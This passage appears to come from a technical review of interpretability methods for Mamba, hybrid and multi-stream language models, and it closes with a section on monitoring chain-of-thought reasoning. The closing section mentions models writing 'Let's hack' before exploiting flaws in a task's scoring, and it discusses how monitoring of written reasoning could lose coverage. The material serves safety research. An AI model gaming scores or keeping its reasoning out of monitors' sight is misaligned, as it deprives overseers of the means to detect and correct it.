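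Another test replaced each model's computation with a single linear map from the subject to the answer. The map reproduced more than half of the model's answers for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

Sharma and colleagues could only partly adapt one method, attention knock-out, to Mamba. In a transformer, researchers set the attention weight between two tokens to zero and check whether the model still answers correctly. Mamba passes each token through a short convolution, which mixes it with the few tokens before it, and then through a nonlinear function before it reaches the recurrent state, so they found it hard to remove what one token passes to one particular later token. Instead, they replaced a token's input with an average value, which hid it from every later token at once. Blocking the subject did the most damage in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48, broadly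 as in GPT models. But they couldn't tell whether the information had gone straight to the last token or through the tokens in between.

Their answer to whether transformer methods carry over was a qualified "yes".

### Making knock-out work

The solution was to write Mamba's recurrence as a kind of attention. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, expanded the update rule for one channel until the output at position $t$ was a weighted sum of all the inputs so far:

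$$y_t=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}\,x_j,\qquad \alpha_{tj}=C_t\,(A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j$$

The weight $\alpha_{tj}$ depends on how token $j$ entered the state ($B_j$), how much of it remained after later updates (the product of the $A$ terms), and how the layer reads the state at $t$ ($C_t$). Unlike attention weights, these weights don't add up to 1 and can be negative. Ali and colleagues estimate that Mamba produces about a thousand times as many tables of weights as a transformer, because every channel has its own. That is too many for researchers to inspect one by one, as they did with attention heads.

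In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) used this form to cut the link between a chosen pair of tokens by setting $\alpha_{tj}$ to zero across nine consecutive layers. They tested Mamba, Mamba-2 and GPT-2 in several sizes, and a larger Mamba model called Falcon-Mamba, on 672 facts that all the models in the main comparison had predicted correctly.

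Every model depended on a direct link from the subject to the last token in the later-middle layers, which filled the gap that Sharma and colleagues had left. Other links differed between the architectures. GPT-2 relied heavily on the first token of the text, whatever it was, but the Mamba models didn't. GPT-2 also needed the words that state the relation, such as "is owned by", in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models needed them in late ones. Endy and colleagues also checked two newer transformer families, Llama 3 and Mistral, whose overall pattern differed from Mamba's too.

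One odd result remains unexplained. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from passing information to itself in Mamba's final nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. This didn't happen in Mamba-2. The researchers acknowledge that knock-outs create conditions that never occur in normal use, so some effects may come from the intervention itself.

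They also used a property that attention lacks. Parts of Mamba's state fade at different rates, which can be read from the weights. Cutting only the slowest-fading third of the features between the subject and the last token had almost the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fastest-fading third had very little effect.

The formula also shows that this kind of knock-out can miss part of a token's influence. Setting $\alpha_{tj}$ to zero removes what token $j$ adds to the output at $t$. But $A_j$ also depends on token $j$, and it controls how much the state retains of everything before that token. The knock-out therefore leaves in place any effect token $j$ has by making the model forget earlier tokens.

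### One token late

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) were the first to look for a whole circuit in Mamba. They used the indirect object identification task that researchers had studied in GPT-2, but with three names instead of two. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, and the model has to supply the remaining name, "Lucas". Their model, which had 370 million parameters and 48 layers, got about 96% of these sentences right.

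Layer 39 was a bottleneck. In one experiment, the researchers stopped every layer from passing useful information between tokens, then restored layers one at a time until accuracy was back to about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first one they needed, and layer 15 was also in every set of restored layers. Layer 39 also represents names simply enough that subtracting the average activation for one name and adding the average for another changed the model's answer to the intended name more than 95% of the time.

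In layer 39, however, a name entered the recurrent state at the position after the name, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had not expected. They used patching to trace this to the convolution, which moved the information forward by one token, but they could not say why. They explained only part of the circuit and did not determine what happens between tokens before layer 39 or how later layers decode the result.

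In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang, Ge and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied GPT-2, found the same shift in Mamba's version of the induction head and named it "off-by-one". When a text contains "Mrs Dursley smiled" and later "Mrs" again, a transformer uses a pair of attention heads in different layers to predict "Dursley".

Wang and colleagues traced the equivalent steps in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and 24 layers:

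- At "smiled", the convolution in layer 17 combines information from "Mrs" and "Dursley".
- The combined information enters layer 17's recurrent state and stays there as the text continues.
- At the second "Mrs", the layer retrieves it from the state and raises the score of "Dursley".

To test this, they ran the model on random sequences and replaced individual activations with ones from a run in which the second token of the pair was different. Patching the state in layer 17 lowered the score of the right answer by 8 to 10 points at distances from 8 to 128 tokens. No other layer had an effect much larger than 2 points. Patching the input to that state one position after the name lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, while the same patch at the name's own position changed it by about 0.01.

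Mamba uses the same overall method as a transformer. It pairs each token with the one before it, stores the pair and looks it up later. Wang and colleagues call this comparison qualitative because they had no measure of how similar two circuits are. Mamba's convolution does the job of the first attention head, so one layer can do what takes a transformer two. Mamba could in principle store the name without the delay, and it is still unclear why training produces the delay.

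The shift is small, but it can mislead anyone who assumes that a token's information enters the state at that token. It may explain part of the difference Endy and colleagues reported. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject's last token is "Music". If its information enters the state at "is", knocking out the relation words also removes part of the subject. The Mamba models might then seem to depend on the relation words in late layers when they actually depend on the subject. Endy and colleagues treat the convolution as if it doesn't move information between tokens, so their method doesn't distinguish these possibilities. Sharma and colleagues' cruder method avoids the problem because it blocks a token before the convolution.

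The same issue affects transcoders, a newer tool. These are sparse networks that imitate what a layer does so that researchers can trace how one feature leads to another. In transformers, a transcoder usually imitates a feed-forward layer. Mamba has no feed-forward layers, so the blog post *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* trains a transcoder on each whole Mamba layer of a four-layer model that writes simple children's stories.

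One feature activated on "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", where the model predicts "hungry". Activating it artificially on "I'm so" alone changed the top prediction from "excited" to "hungry", and activating it during story-writing produced stories about food. The author traced the feature back to the word "eat" through a single channel of the first layer. To keep the calculation manageable, the method treats the convolution as if it only made signals stronger or weaker, which the author calls a "brute approximation". In a layer with the off-by-one shift, the trace could lead to the wrong word.

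### Amplifying a bottleneck

Most of this work aimed to explain Mamba, but Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to improve it in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They measured how widely each layer of the 130-million-parameter Mamba model spreads its work over its parameters. Layer 20 stood out, and they interpreted it as a bottleneck that forces varied information through a narrow set of parameters. They then looked for activations in that layer that vary strongly with Mamba's step size, which controls how much of each new token enters the state. Multiplying the most important of these by 5, and another group by 2, improved scores by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. They tuned the settings on general text and didn't adjust them for each benchmark.

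There are reasons to be careful with this number. The researchers' list of models includes Stable-Mamba, their own redesign, and a steered version of Mamba. They amplified 590 of the layer's 768 activation dimensions, which is a lot for a narrow bottleneck. They also report a 17.5% gain on IFEval, a test of following instructions, which is hard to reconcile with their separate comparison of layers. There, steering layer 20 left accuracy unchanged at 72.5%, while steering the neighbouring layers lowered it to between 59% and 69%. That comparison suggests that layer 20 tolerates steering better than its neighbours, not that steering helps.

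Stable-Mamba, which was trained from scratch to avoid the bottleneck, did better on several long-context tests. But it combines seven changes that weren't tested separately, so its success is weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

The universality hypothesis, which began with image models, covers features as well as circuits. Wang and colleagues compared features on a large scale in Pythia, a transformer with 160 million parameters, and Mamba, a recurrent model with 130 million. Both were trained on the same text with the same tokenization, so the comparison can test whether similar features arise in different architectures, which comparisons between transformers cannot do.

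They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer, each with 24,576 features, and ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature $i$, they searched all the Mamba features for the one whose activity over those tokens was most similar:

$$\rho_i=\max_j\;\text{corr}(v_i,\,v_j)$$

Here $v_i$ is the list of a feature's activations on every token. A correlation of 1 means two features rise and fall together perfectly.

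This score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even two autoencoders trained on the same model learn somewhat different features. Wang and colleagues repeated the search on a second Pythia model, trained from a different random initialization, and on a second set of autoencoders for the original Pythia.

| What they matched with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
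| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of Pythia trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Features of the same Pythia, from a second set of autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average correlation by only 0.02 compared with retraining the same architecture, and for more than 60% of features the difference was close to zero. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 tended to match one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. A small RWKV model gave nearly the same results, with slightly lower correlations.

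The comparison slightly favours Mamba, which had twice as many layers as Pythia and so twice as many autoencoders. Each Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba and 295,000 in the other Pythia model, so its best match in Mamba was more likely to score high by chance.

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba that scored above 0.95, but most of these respond to something simple that any text-predicting model has to register, such as one particular word, a punctuation mark or a digit. More complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. The evidence for shared features is therefore weakest for abstract concepts, which matter most for detecting deception or harmful intent. The lower scores aren't evidence of a difference between architectures, because complex features also matched less well between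 the two Pythia models.

A high correlation also shows only that two features are active on the same tokens, and the models could still use them differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders find only some of a model's features, and the ones they miss might be less similar across models.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied refusal, a behaviour directly relevant to safety, in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. They found that attention-based, state-space and recurrent models represent refusal in similar ways, but that the usefulness of the representation depends on where in the model researchers read it.

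### How far does universality go?

These results support a limited form of universality. Small language models trained on similar text represent many of the same things, whether they move information with attention or recurrence. There is weaker evidence that they process information in the same way. Both kinds of model recall facts at the end of the subject's name and complete repeated sequences by a similar method, but they use different components to do so, and some of the positions and layers also differ.

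Sharma and colleagues suggest that the similarity comes from reading left to right and has little to do with neural networks in general. A model that reads this way can't recognise "Michael Jordan" until it reaches "Jordan", which is also when recognition becomes useful, so any left-to-right architecture would recall facts at that point. If they are right, the pattern should hold for future recurrent designs but might not for text diffusion models, which don't read in one direction.

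The choice of methods also made positive results more likely. Paulo and colleagues left out circuit analysis and tested methods that need little more than a residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV share with transformers. Wang and colleagues chose autoencoders because they work on any architecture. When they compared individual neurons instead, they found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba. This is probably because single neurons correspond poorly to concepts, but it shows how much the measured similarity depends on the unit of comparison. Circuit comparisons are also hard to interpret. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports that causal tests don't identify a unique circuit for the state sink phenomenon in Mamba-2. If one model can have several valid circuits for the same behaviour, finding a familiar one in Mamba doesn't prove it is the main one.

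The largest recurrent models in these studies had about 7 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 400 times as many. Most of the detailed work used much smaller models and tasks with one-word answers. It also concentrated on the original Mamba, whose state fades but which lacks the step that layers in K3 and Qwen3.5 use to erase a single stored association. The knock-out method should extend to those layers, because their output is still a weighted sum of what earlier tokens wrote, but the erasing step gives each token another way to affect what the others contribute.

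Researchers have also only begun to directly examine the recurrent state, where a recurrent model stores information from earlier input. Wang and colleagues, like most researchers, trained their autoencoders on the residual stream. *WriteSAE* (2026) proposes autoencoders for the recurrent state.

The texts in the main experiments were also short. Sharma and colleagues used single sentences, and Wang and colleagues' induction test covered gaps of up to 128 tokens. Recurrent models differ most from transformers when a text contains more than the state can hold, and these experiments hardly tested that. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* treats it as an open question whether the state's limited capacity changes the concepts a model learns. Testing models on texts long enough to overload the state would be a good way to investigate this.

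## What do hybrid models do that transformer-based methods can miss?

A hybrid model stores information about the text it has read in both the KV cache of its attention layers and the fixed-size state of its recurrent layers. A transformer has only the KV cache, so methods developed for transformers use the cache to find information about earlier tokens. Researchers have tested what each store contributes by removing or swapping one of them, and found that the two often serve different functions.

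### Keeping one memory and discarding the other

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies two families of open hybrids. Qwen3.5 alternates Gated DeltaNet and attention layers, while Falcon-H1 runs Mamba and attention side by side in each layer. The researchers saved a model's KV cache and recurrent state after it read a context, then had it answer a question using both, only the KV cache, or only the recurrent state. The model always processed the question normally, so any difference between the answers came from what it had kept of the context.

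The experiments used four small tasks. In the dictionary task, the model had to retrieve one of 15 to 30 made-up entries listed in the context. In the list task, it had to give the item at a given position. In the language task, the context included an instruction to answer only in a particular language, such as French, and the question was in English. In the persona task, the context described a character, such as a pirate or a detective, and a separate language model judged whether the answer to a neutral question suited that character.

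| Task | Model | Both memories | KV cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Dictionary | Falcon-H1-3B | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| List | Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| List | Falcon-H1-3B | 96% | 83% | 0% |
| Language | Qwen3.5-4B | 97% | 1% | 70% |
| Language | Falcon-H1-3B | 94% | 1% | 79% |
| Persona | Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 14% | 49% |
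| Persona | Falcon-H1-3B | 71% | 6% | 28% |

The models kept 64% to 98% of their full accuracy at exact retrieval when they had only the KV cache. They retrieved nothing with only the recurrent state, even from very short lists and dictionaries, so a lack of space in the state can't explain the failure. Language and persona depended mainly on the recurrent state.

The language result is odd because the KV cache still contained the instruction. It suggests that a hybrid can recall an instruction without following it. When asked which language it should use, Qwen3.5-9B with only the KV cache gave the right name in English, such as "French", 90% of the time, and in the language itself, such as "Français", only 5% of the time. With only the recurrent state, it gave the English name 10% of the time and the native name 95% of the time.

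Discarding a memory puts a model in a condition that never arises in normal use, and some of the failures could come from that mismatch. Afendulev and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, called state-swap, in which both memories came from real contexts. They wrote two contexts, each with its own dictionary and language instruction, and gave the model the KV cache from one and the recurrent state from the other. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B always took the dictionary value from the context that supplied the KV cache and the language from the one that supplied the recurrent state. Falcon-H1-3B did the same in 99% of cases.

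The split is weaker in larger Falcon-H1 models. In the state-swap test, the version with 34 billion parameters gave the expected combination only 71% to 72% of the time. Its persona result reversed, with a score of 33% with the KV cache alone and 18% with the recurrent state alone, and the 7-billion version showed a small difference in the same direction. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen3.5-27B scored 31% with the KV cache alone and 66% with the recurrent state alone, in line with the smaller Qwen models. Falcon-H1's parallel design might be responsible, but Falcon-H1 was the only parallel family in the study. Kimi Linear, the smaller predecessor of today's leading open model, Kimi K3, scored 14% on persona with the KV cache alone and 80% with the recurrent state alone.

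The recurrent state seems to hold the gist of a context instead of its exact words. Afendulev and colleagues used a test from human memory research, in which a list contains related words such as "bed", "rest" and "pillow" but not "sleep". When Qwen3.5-4B had only the recurrent state, it wrongly identified the missing related word as part of the list 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated words. It never made this mistake when it had only the KV cache. Models working from the recurrent state also tended to report that "sunlight" had been in a list that contained "sunflower" and "moonlight".

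### The ball, Alice and the garden

Those experiments kept, discarded or swapped each memory as a whole, whereas Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, followed a single piece of information from layer to layer. Suppose a story says the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. To answer "Where is the ...", a model has to work out "Alice", a name that isn't in the question, and then use that name to find "garden". Kale and colleagues call the intermediate answer a key because the model uses it to look up the location.

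To find the key, they copied the residual stream at the last token of one story into the same layer of another. In the donor story, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office. The other story has 17 facts and asks about a pen, which is in the bedroom. It also places Alice in the garden, Bob in the kitchen and Carol in the hall, and the fact about Bob is on the same line as the fact about Alice in the donor story. After the transplant, the place that gained most showed what the copied vector contained:

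- "Office" would mean that it already contained the donor's final answer.
- "Garden" would mean that it contained the key, "Alice", which the model then looked up in the new story.
- "Kitchen" would mean that it contained only the line number of the fact.

None of these explanations predicts "hall", so the researchers used it as a baseline. With $\Delta$ for the change in a place's score after the transplant,

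$$\text{key effect}=\Delta(\text{garden})-\Delta(\text{hall})$$

They measured this at every layer of twelve models, including transformers and hybrids. In every model, the key effect peaked just before a layer containing attention and dropped across that layer, while the score of the donor's own answer jumped. In Nemotron-H, an NVIDIA hybrid, 28 layers mix information between tokens, and the 4 that use attention accounted for 95% of the rise in that score. When the researchers moved Alice to a different place in the second story, that place ranked first among seven candidates in 86% of cases, against 14% by chance. The copied vector also contained some information about the line number, but the key had a stronger effect.

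Recurrent layers carried the key to the attention layer that used it. Kale and colleagues ran one donor story about Alice and another about Bob, then replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers in the Alice run with those from the Bob run. In all four hybrids they tested, this weakened the lookup of Alice and created part of a lookup of Bob. Swapping the outputs of other recurrent layers, chosen because they seemed to contribute almost nothing to the key, also created some of Bob's lookup but left Alice's nearly intact. The results therefore best support the claim that the model needed the selected layers to find Alice.

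The recurrent layers probably didn't determine the name alone. In all five hybrids that alternate layer types, a probe's ability to read the key from the residual stream improved most across an attention layer. At the later attention layer, eight heads were enough to reproduce almost all of the key effect in Nemotron-H and about 70% of it in Granite-H, another hybrid. An analysis limited to attention heads could find where the model identifies Alice and where it looks her up, but would miss part of what happens in between.

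In an NVIDIA hybrid called Nano, recurrence also restored a key that attention had used. The key's effect dropped across layer 33, an attention layer, and recovered mainly at layer 37, a recurrent layer, before another attention layer used the key at layer 42. To isolate layer 37's contribution, the experiment first removed the copy of the key that came from earlier layers. Replacing layer 37's output then removed 64% of the remaining effect.

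### A lookup after the last attention layer

The hybrids that Kale and colleagues tested have two to eight recurrent layers after their last attention layer. If retrieval depended on attention alone, it couldn't happen in those layers.

A Mamba-2 layer can in principle look up information in its own state, because it uses a query to read values stored there. Researchers can test this by replacing the state and leaving the query alone. Kale and colleagues gave the model the original story, with the ball, Alice and the garden. At the last token, they replaced the states of the final recurrent layers with states from another prompt. One version of that prompt put Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and the other swapped the two places. If those layers looked Alice up in their own states, the swap should make "kitchen" more likely.

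In four of seven hybrids, the exchange multiplied the odds of the place in memory by 1.3 to 2.7, depending on the model and on which place the researchers compared it with. In Nemotron-H, the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" rose by a factor of 2.7 on average, and rose in all 200 stories. Exchanging two places that the question didn't concern multiplied the odds by only 1.06. When the researchers rearranged the facts so that the key and the line number pointed to different places, the answer moved towards the place stored under the key.

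The effect is modest. The model usually still chose the correct answer because attention had already given it a large lead. If "garden" starts out 20 times as likely as "kitchen", dividing that ratio by 2.7 still leaves it about 7 times as likely. The recurrent lookup mattered more when the researchers left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token. The exchange then put the place from memory first in an additional 22% of stories in Nemotron-H, and in an additional 1% to 11% in the other three models.

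A hybrid model's design doesn't reliably predict whether it retrieves from its recurrent state. RecurrentGemma-9B doesn't, which is unsurprising because its recurrent state is a plain vector with no keys to query. But Nemotron-H-47B and Nano-12B-v2 have suitable memories and showed no effect either. Nano-9B-v2 did, although NVIDIA made it by shrinking Nano-12B-v2. Even Nemotron-H stopped retrieving this way when the stories used numbers instead of places. Researchers therefore have to test each model on the kind of material they want to know about.

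### Does retrieval depend only on attention?

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) concluded that the state-space layers in three hybrid models contribute nothing to retrieval. They tested two sizes of RecurrentGemma and the 51-billion-parameter Jamba-Mini-1.6 on finding one sentence hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text. When they switched off all the attention heads, accuracy fell to zero in all three models. Repeating the text and the question, which can help recurrent models, didn't restore it.

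Later work supports most of this. Afendulev and colleagues tested nine hybrids using only their recurrent state, and none scored above 2% on either exact-retrieval task, so these models need attention to retrieve exact items.

The claim that only attention contributes is too strong. Switching off a component can show that a model needs it, but not that the other components do nothing. If attention has to identify Alice before a recurrent layer can look her up, removing attention disables both steps. Tests that count only correct answers also miss contributions that make an answer more likely without making it the model's top answer, which is the kind Kale and colleagues usually found. Still, the studies don't contradict each other about any particular model. RecurrentGemma showed no recurrent lookup in the later study either, and Kale and colleagues didn't run that test on Jamba.

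Attention also contributes more than the recurrent state on more realistic tasks. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, gave Qwen3.5-4B questions about documents averaging 84,000 tokens. It answered 30.2% correctly when both attention and the recurrent state could carry information from the document to the question, 20.2% when only attention could, and 5.1% when only the recurrent state could. The recurrent state mattered more when the answer didn't appear word for word in the document or depended on several passages.

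Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 34.6% with both memories and to 25.0% with attention alone, but left it at about 5% with the recurrent state alone. Lee and colleagues then added a training exercise in which attention couldn't reach the earlier text, which forced the model to use its recurrent state. With the same total computation, accuracy was 3.9 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, and almost all of the gain came on longer texts. Further training can therefore change which memory a model relies on, so an analysis of a hybrid done before safety training may not describe the model that a company releases.

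### What this means for alignment

Suppose a safety team wants to know why a hybrid keeps playing a role that a user set up much earlier in a conversation. In a transformer, the team could look for attention heads that read the description of the role. In a hybrid like Qwen3.5 or Kimi Linear, some heads might read it too, but the recurrent state may do more to keep the model in the role. A team that studied only the heads would miss the recurrent state's effect. It could also wrongly take the presence of an instruction in the KV cache as evidence that the model is following it.

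None of these studies shows that dangerous traits hide in the recurrent state. The personas were characters such as wizards and cowboys, described openly in the prompts. The experiments didn't test deception, hidden goals or harmful personas. A natural next experiment would be to run state-swap on a conversation in which a model has adopted a harmful persona.

Other tools can also examine the recurrent state indirectly, because recurrent layers write their outputs to the residual stream, where a probe can detect them. Bosco and Srinivasan controlled refusals in a hybrid and other architectures with a direction estimated from a layer's output before the model adds it to the stream. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders for hybrids, trained on every layer of several Qwen3.5 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. These autoencoders analyse the residual stream, so they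 can detect what recurrent layers have written there but not information that remains only in the state. That gap would matter if, for example, the state held an instruction that takes effect only when a certain word appears.

Ordinary software can also give misleading results. Afendulev and colleagues warn that most public programs for hybrid layers use a saved recurrent state only when they process one token at a time. If they receive a whole question at once, they start from an empty state without reporting an error. In one model, restoring the state made no difference to the output until the researchers entered the question token by token. Someone who didn't check could easily conclude that the recurrent state contained nothing useful.

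### Several residual streams instead of one

Recurrent layers change how information moves between tokens. Some developers have also changed how it moves between layers, which affects probes and steering vectors. Both tools needed little adjustment for Mamba, but they assume a single residual stream to which every layer adds its output.

Hyper-connections replace that stream with several parallel ones, usually four. If $X_l$ has one row for each stream, a layer $F_l$ updates it by

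$$X_{l+1}=H^{\text{res}}_l X_l+(H^{\text{post}}_l)^\top F_l(H^{\text{pre}}_l X_l)$$

The weights in $H^{\text{pre}}$ blend the streams into one vector for the layer to process. The weights in $H^{\text{post}}$ set how much of the layer's output each stream receives, and $H^{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams with one another. All three can vary from token to token.

Suppose two streams hold the numbers 10 and 2. If the layer reads half of each, its input is 5 + 1 = 6. Suppose its output is 4, and all of it is added to the first stream and a quarter of it to the second. If the mixing step also moves a tenth of each stream into the other, mixing alone gives 9.2 and 2.8. Adding the layer's output makes the streams 9.2 + 4 = 13.2 and 2.8 + 1 = 3.8.

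Over many layers, unrestricted mixing can amplify signals until training becomes unstable. *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) prevents this by requiring the weights in every row and column of $H^{\text{res}}$ to be non-negative and add up to 1. DeepSeek's V4 models use this version (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Tencent's Hy4-preview and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next have related designs with four streams. DeepSeek V4 and Hy4-preview use attention throughout, so the change affects transformers as well as hybrids.

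Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They trained a model of 781 million parameters with four streams and adapted activation patching to work on one stream at a time. They also removed two streams together, then restored one to see how much of the damage it repaired. Streams 0 and 2 could largely replace each other. When the researchers removed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% of the damage but restoring stream 1 repaired only 67%, although the two held similar representations. The model was weak and passed a check that it knew the answer on only 65 of about 21,900 factual prompts, so these percentages describe changes in its predictions generally, not its recall of facts.

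Findings about residual streams in small models may not hold in large ones. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that one stream came to dominate, and probes for meaning pointed to the same stream. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers, and found that a typical layer used about two of the four streams, and that which ones it used changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 were the main source at 32 of 44 reading points in the first half of the network, and streams 2 and 3 at 36 of 42 in the second half. Studying a single stream may therefore not be enough, because a probe attached to stream 0 throughout could lose track of information that later layers use.

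Zhao and colleagues also found that the model is simpler in some ways than its design allows. The streams hardly mix in the model's second half, where removing the mixing raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.9%. Removing it in the first half raised perplexity by 41%, but replacing each token's mixing weights with fixed averages raised it by only 0.2%. Researchers might therefore be able to treat the mixing as a fixed linear step, which would make information much easier to trace through the streams. They couldn't simply discard streams, though, because accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 96% to 58% when each layer could write to only two streams per token.

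### Attention across layers

Kimi K3 changes the residual stream in another way. Moonshot's Kimi Team introduced the design, called attention residuals, in *Attention Residuals* (2026). An ordinary residual stream adds up every earlier output with the same weight. The total grows with depth, so later layers have to produce larger and larger outputs to have any influence. With attention residuals, each layer takes its own weighted mixture of the earlier outputs:

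$$h_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{i\to l}\,v_i$$

Here $v_0$ is the token's starting vector and the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights $\alpha_{i\to l}$ are positive and add up to 1. A softmax computes them by comparing each output with a vector that layer $l$ has learned, much as ordinary attention compares keys with a query.

Storing every output takes a lot of memory in a large model, so a practical version adds up the outputs within blocks of layers and applies the weights to the block totals. About eight blocks gave most of the benefit. In the Kimi Team's experiments, this version matched an ordinary model trained with 25% more computation. Raschka puts the overhead in K3 at about 4% for training and 2% for running the model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* also uses the block version.

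Attention residuals complicate steering. In an ordinary model, a vector added to the residual stream at layer 10 also reaches the later layers. With attention residuals, the input to layer 10 isn't passed on, so a vector added there reaches later layers only by changing layer 10's output. Researchers could add the vector to that output instead, but one later layer might then give it a weight of 0.3 and another 0.02. The added vector would also change those weights, because the model computes them from the outputs.

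Attention residuals give researchers a new set of weights to study, $\alpha_{i\to l}$, which show how much each layer draws on each earlier output. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether these weights also show which outputs matter. In a model with 600 million parameters, the feed-forward layers gave 60% of their weight to the block in progress and 23% to the token's starting vector. Yet cutting off the starting vector reduced the log-probability of the correct answer about five times as much as cutting off the block in progress. Another source received about 9% of the weight, but cutting it off had no detectable effect. The test used 200 artificial four-option lookup questions, and the model answered only 54% correctly, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. Attention maps have also turned out to be an unreliable guide to what a model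 needs.

### Which tools need revision?

The table shows what the two designs imply for common tools. Apart from those based on work by Peng and colleagues and by Javadov, most entries follow from the formulas, not from experiments.

| Tool | With hyper-connections | With attention residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Has to read one stream, all of them, or the blend that a layer receives | Can read a layer's input, but each layer receives a different mixture |
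| Steering vector | Researchers have to choose which streams to change and by how much | Has little reach if added to a layer's input, and uneven reach if added to its output |
| Logit lens | Has to combine the streams before applying the final matrix | A layer's input is a mixture made for that layer, not a draft of the final vector |
| Sparse autoencoder | Needs training on a chosen stream or on all streams together | May work better on layer or block outputs than on layer inputs |
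| Activation patching | Peng and colleagues adapted it to single streams | Javadov blocked whole groups of earlier outputs, a related method |

None of these revisions looks especially difficult, but researchers have barely begun to test them. The experiments on hyper-connections and attention residuals examine how models use their streams and weights, but don't test whether a steering vector or a deception probe still works. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) doesn't test this either, because it uses the weighting idea to spread a steering vector over several layers without changing the model's own residual connections. A direct test would take a steering vector and a probe that work on an ordinary model and try them on one trained on the same data with hyper-connections or attention residuals.

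## Does reading a model's written reasoning depend on its architecture?

Most leading language models now work through a problem in text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour, usually with other language models. Reading it requires no probes or access to internal components such as attention heads or the residual stream, so a monitor can be used on any model that produces text. But its usefulness depends on how much of the reasoning has to appear in the text, which varies with the architecture.

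In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning anyway, and some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring. Only the first reason depends on architecture. It is also the more robust of the two, because further training could remove a model's tendency to write out reasoning when it doesn't need to. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much each reason has contributed to monitoring's success so far.

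### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Inside a transformer, information moves only up from one layer to the next and, through attention, from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention at layer 10 reads keys and values computed at layer 10 for earlier tokens, so it can't use a result from layer 50. A result from a later layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. A model with 60 layers therefore can't chain more than 60 layers of computation without passing something through the text.

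Suppose five balls, A to E, stand in a row. The balls in positions 1 and 3 are swapped, then those in 3 and 5, then those in 2 and 4. The row goes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA, so ball A ends up in position 5. The order matters, because doing the second swap before the first would leave A in position 3. A model that writes out the row after every swap has to apply only one swap at a time, and anyone can check its work line by line. If it has to answer at once, it must work out the effect of the whole list within its fixed stack of layers.

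Researchers use this puzzle because, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, they can convert any problem in a large family of state-tracking tasks into one about rearranging five or more objects.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a general version of the limit by showing that circuits of constant depth can simulate a transformer whose numbers have limited precision. In such a circuit, the longest chain of operations stays the same length however long the input is. If a widely held conjecture is true, these circuits can't solve the five-ball puzzle for lists of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this limit comes with training in parallel, and that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Their theorem doesn't cover a model that can read its own earlier output, which is why a chain of thought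 helps.

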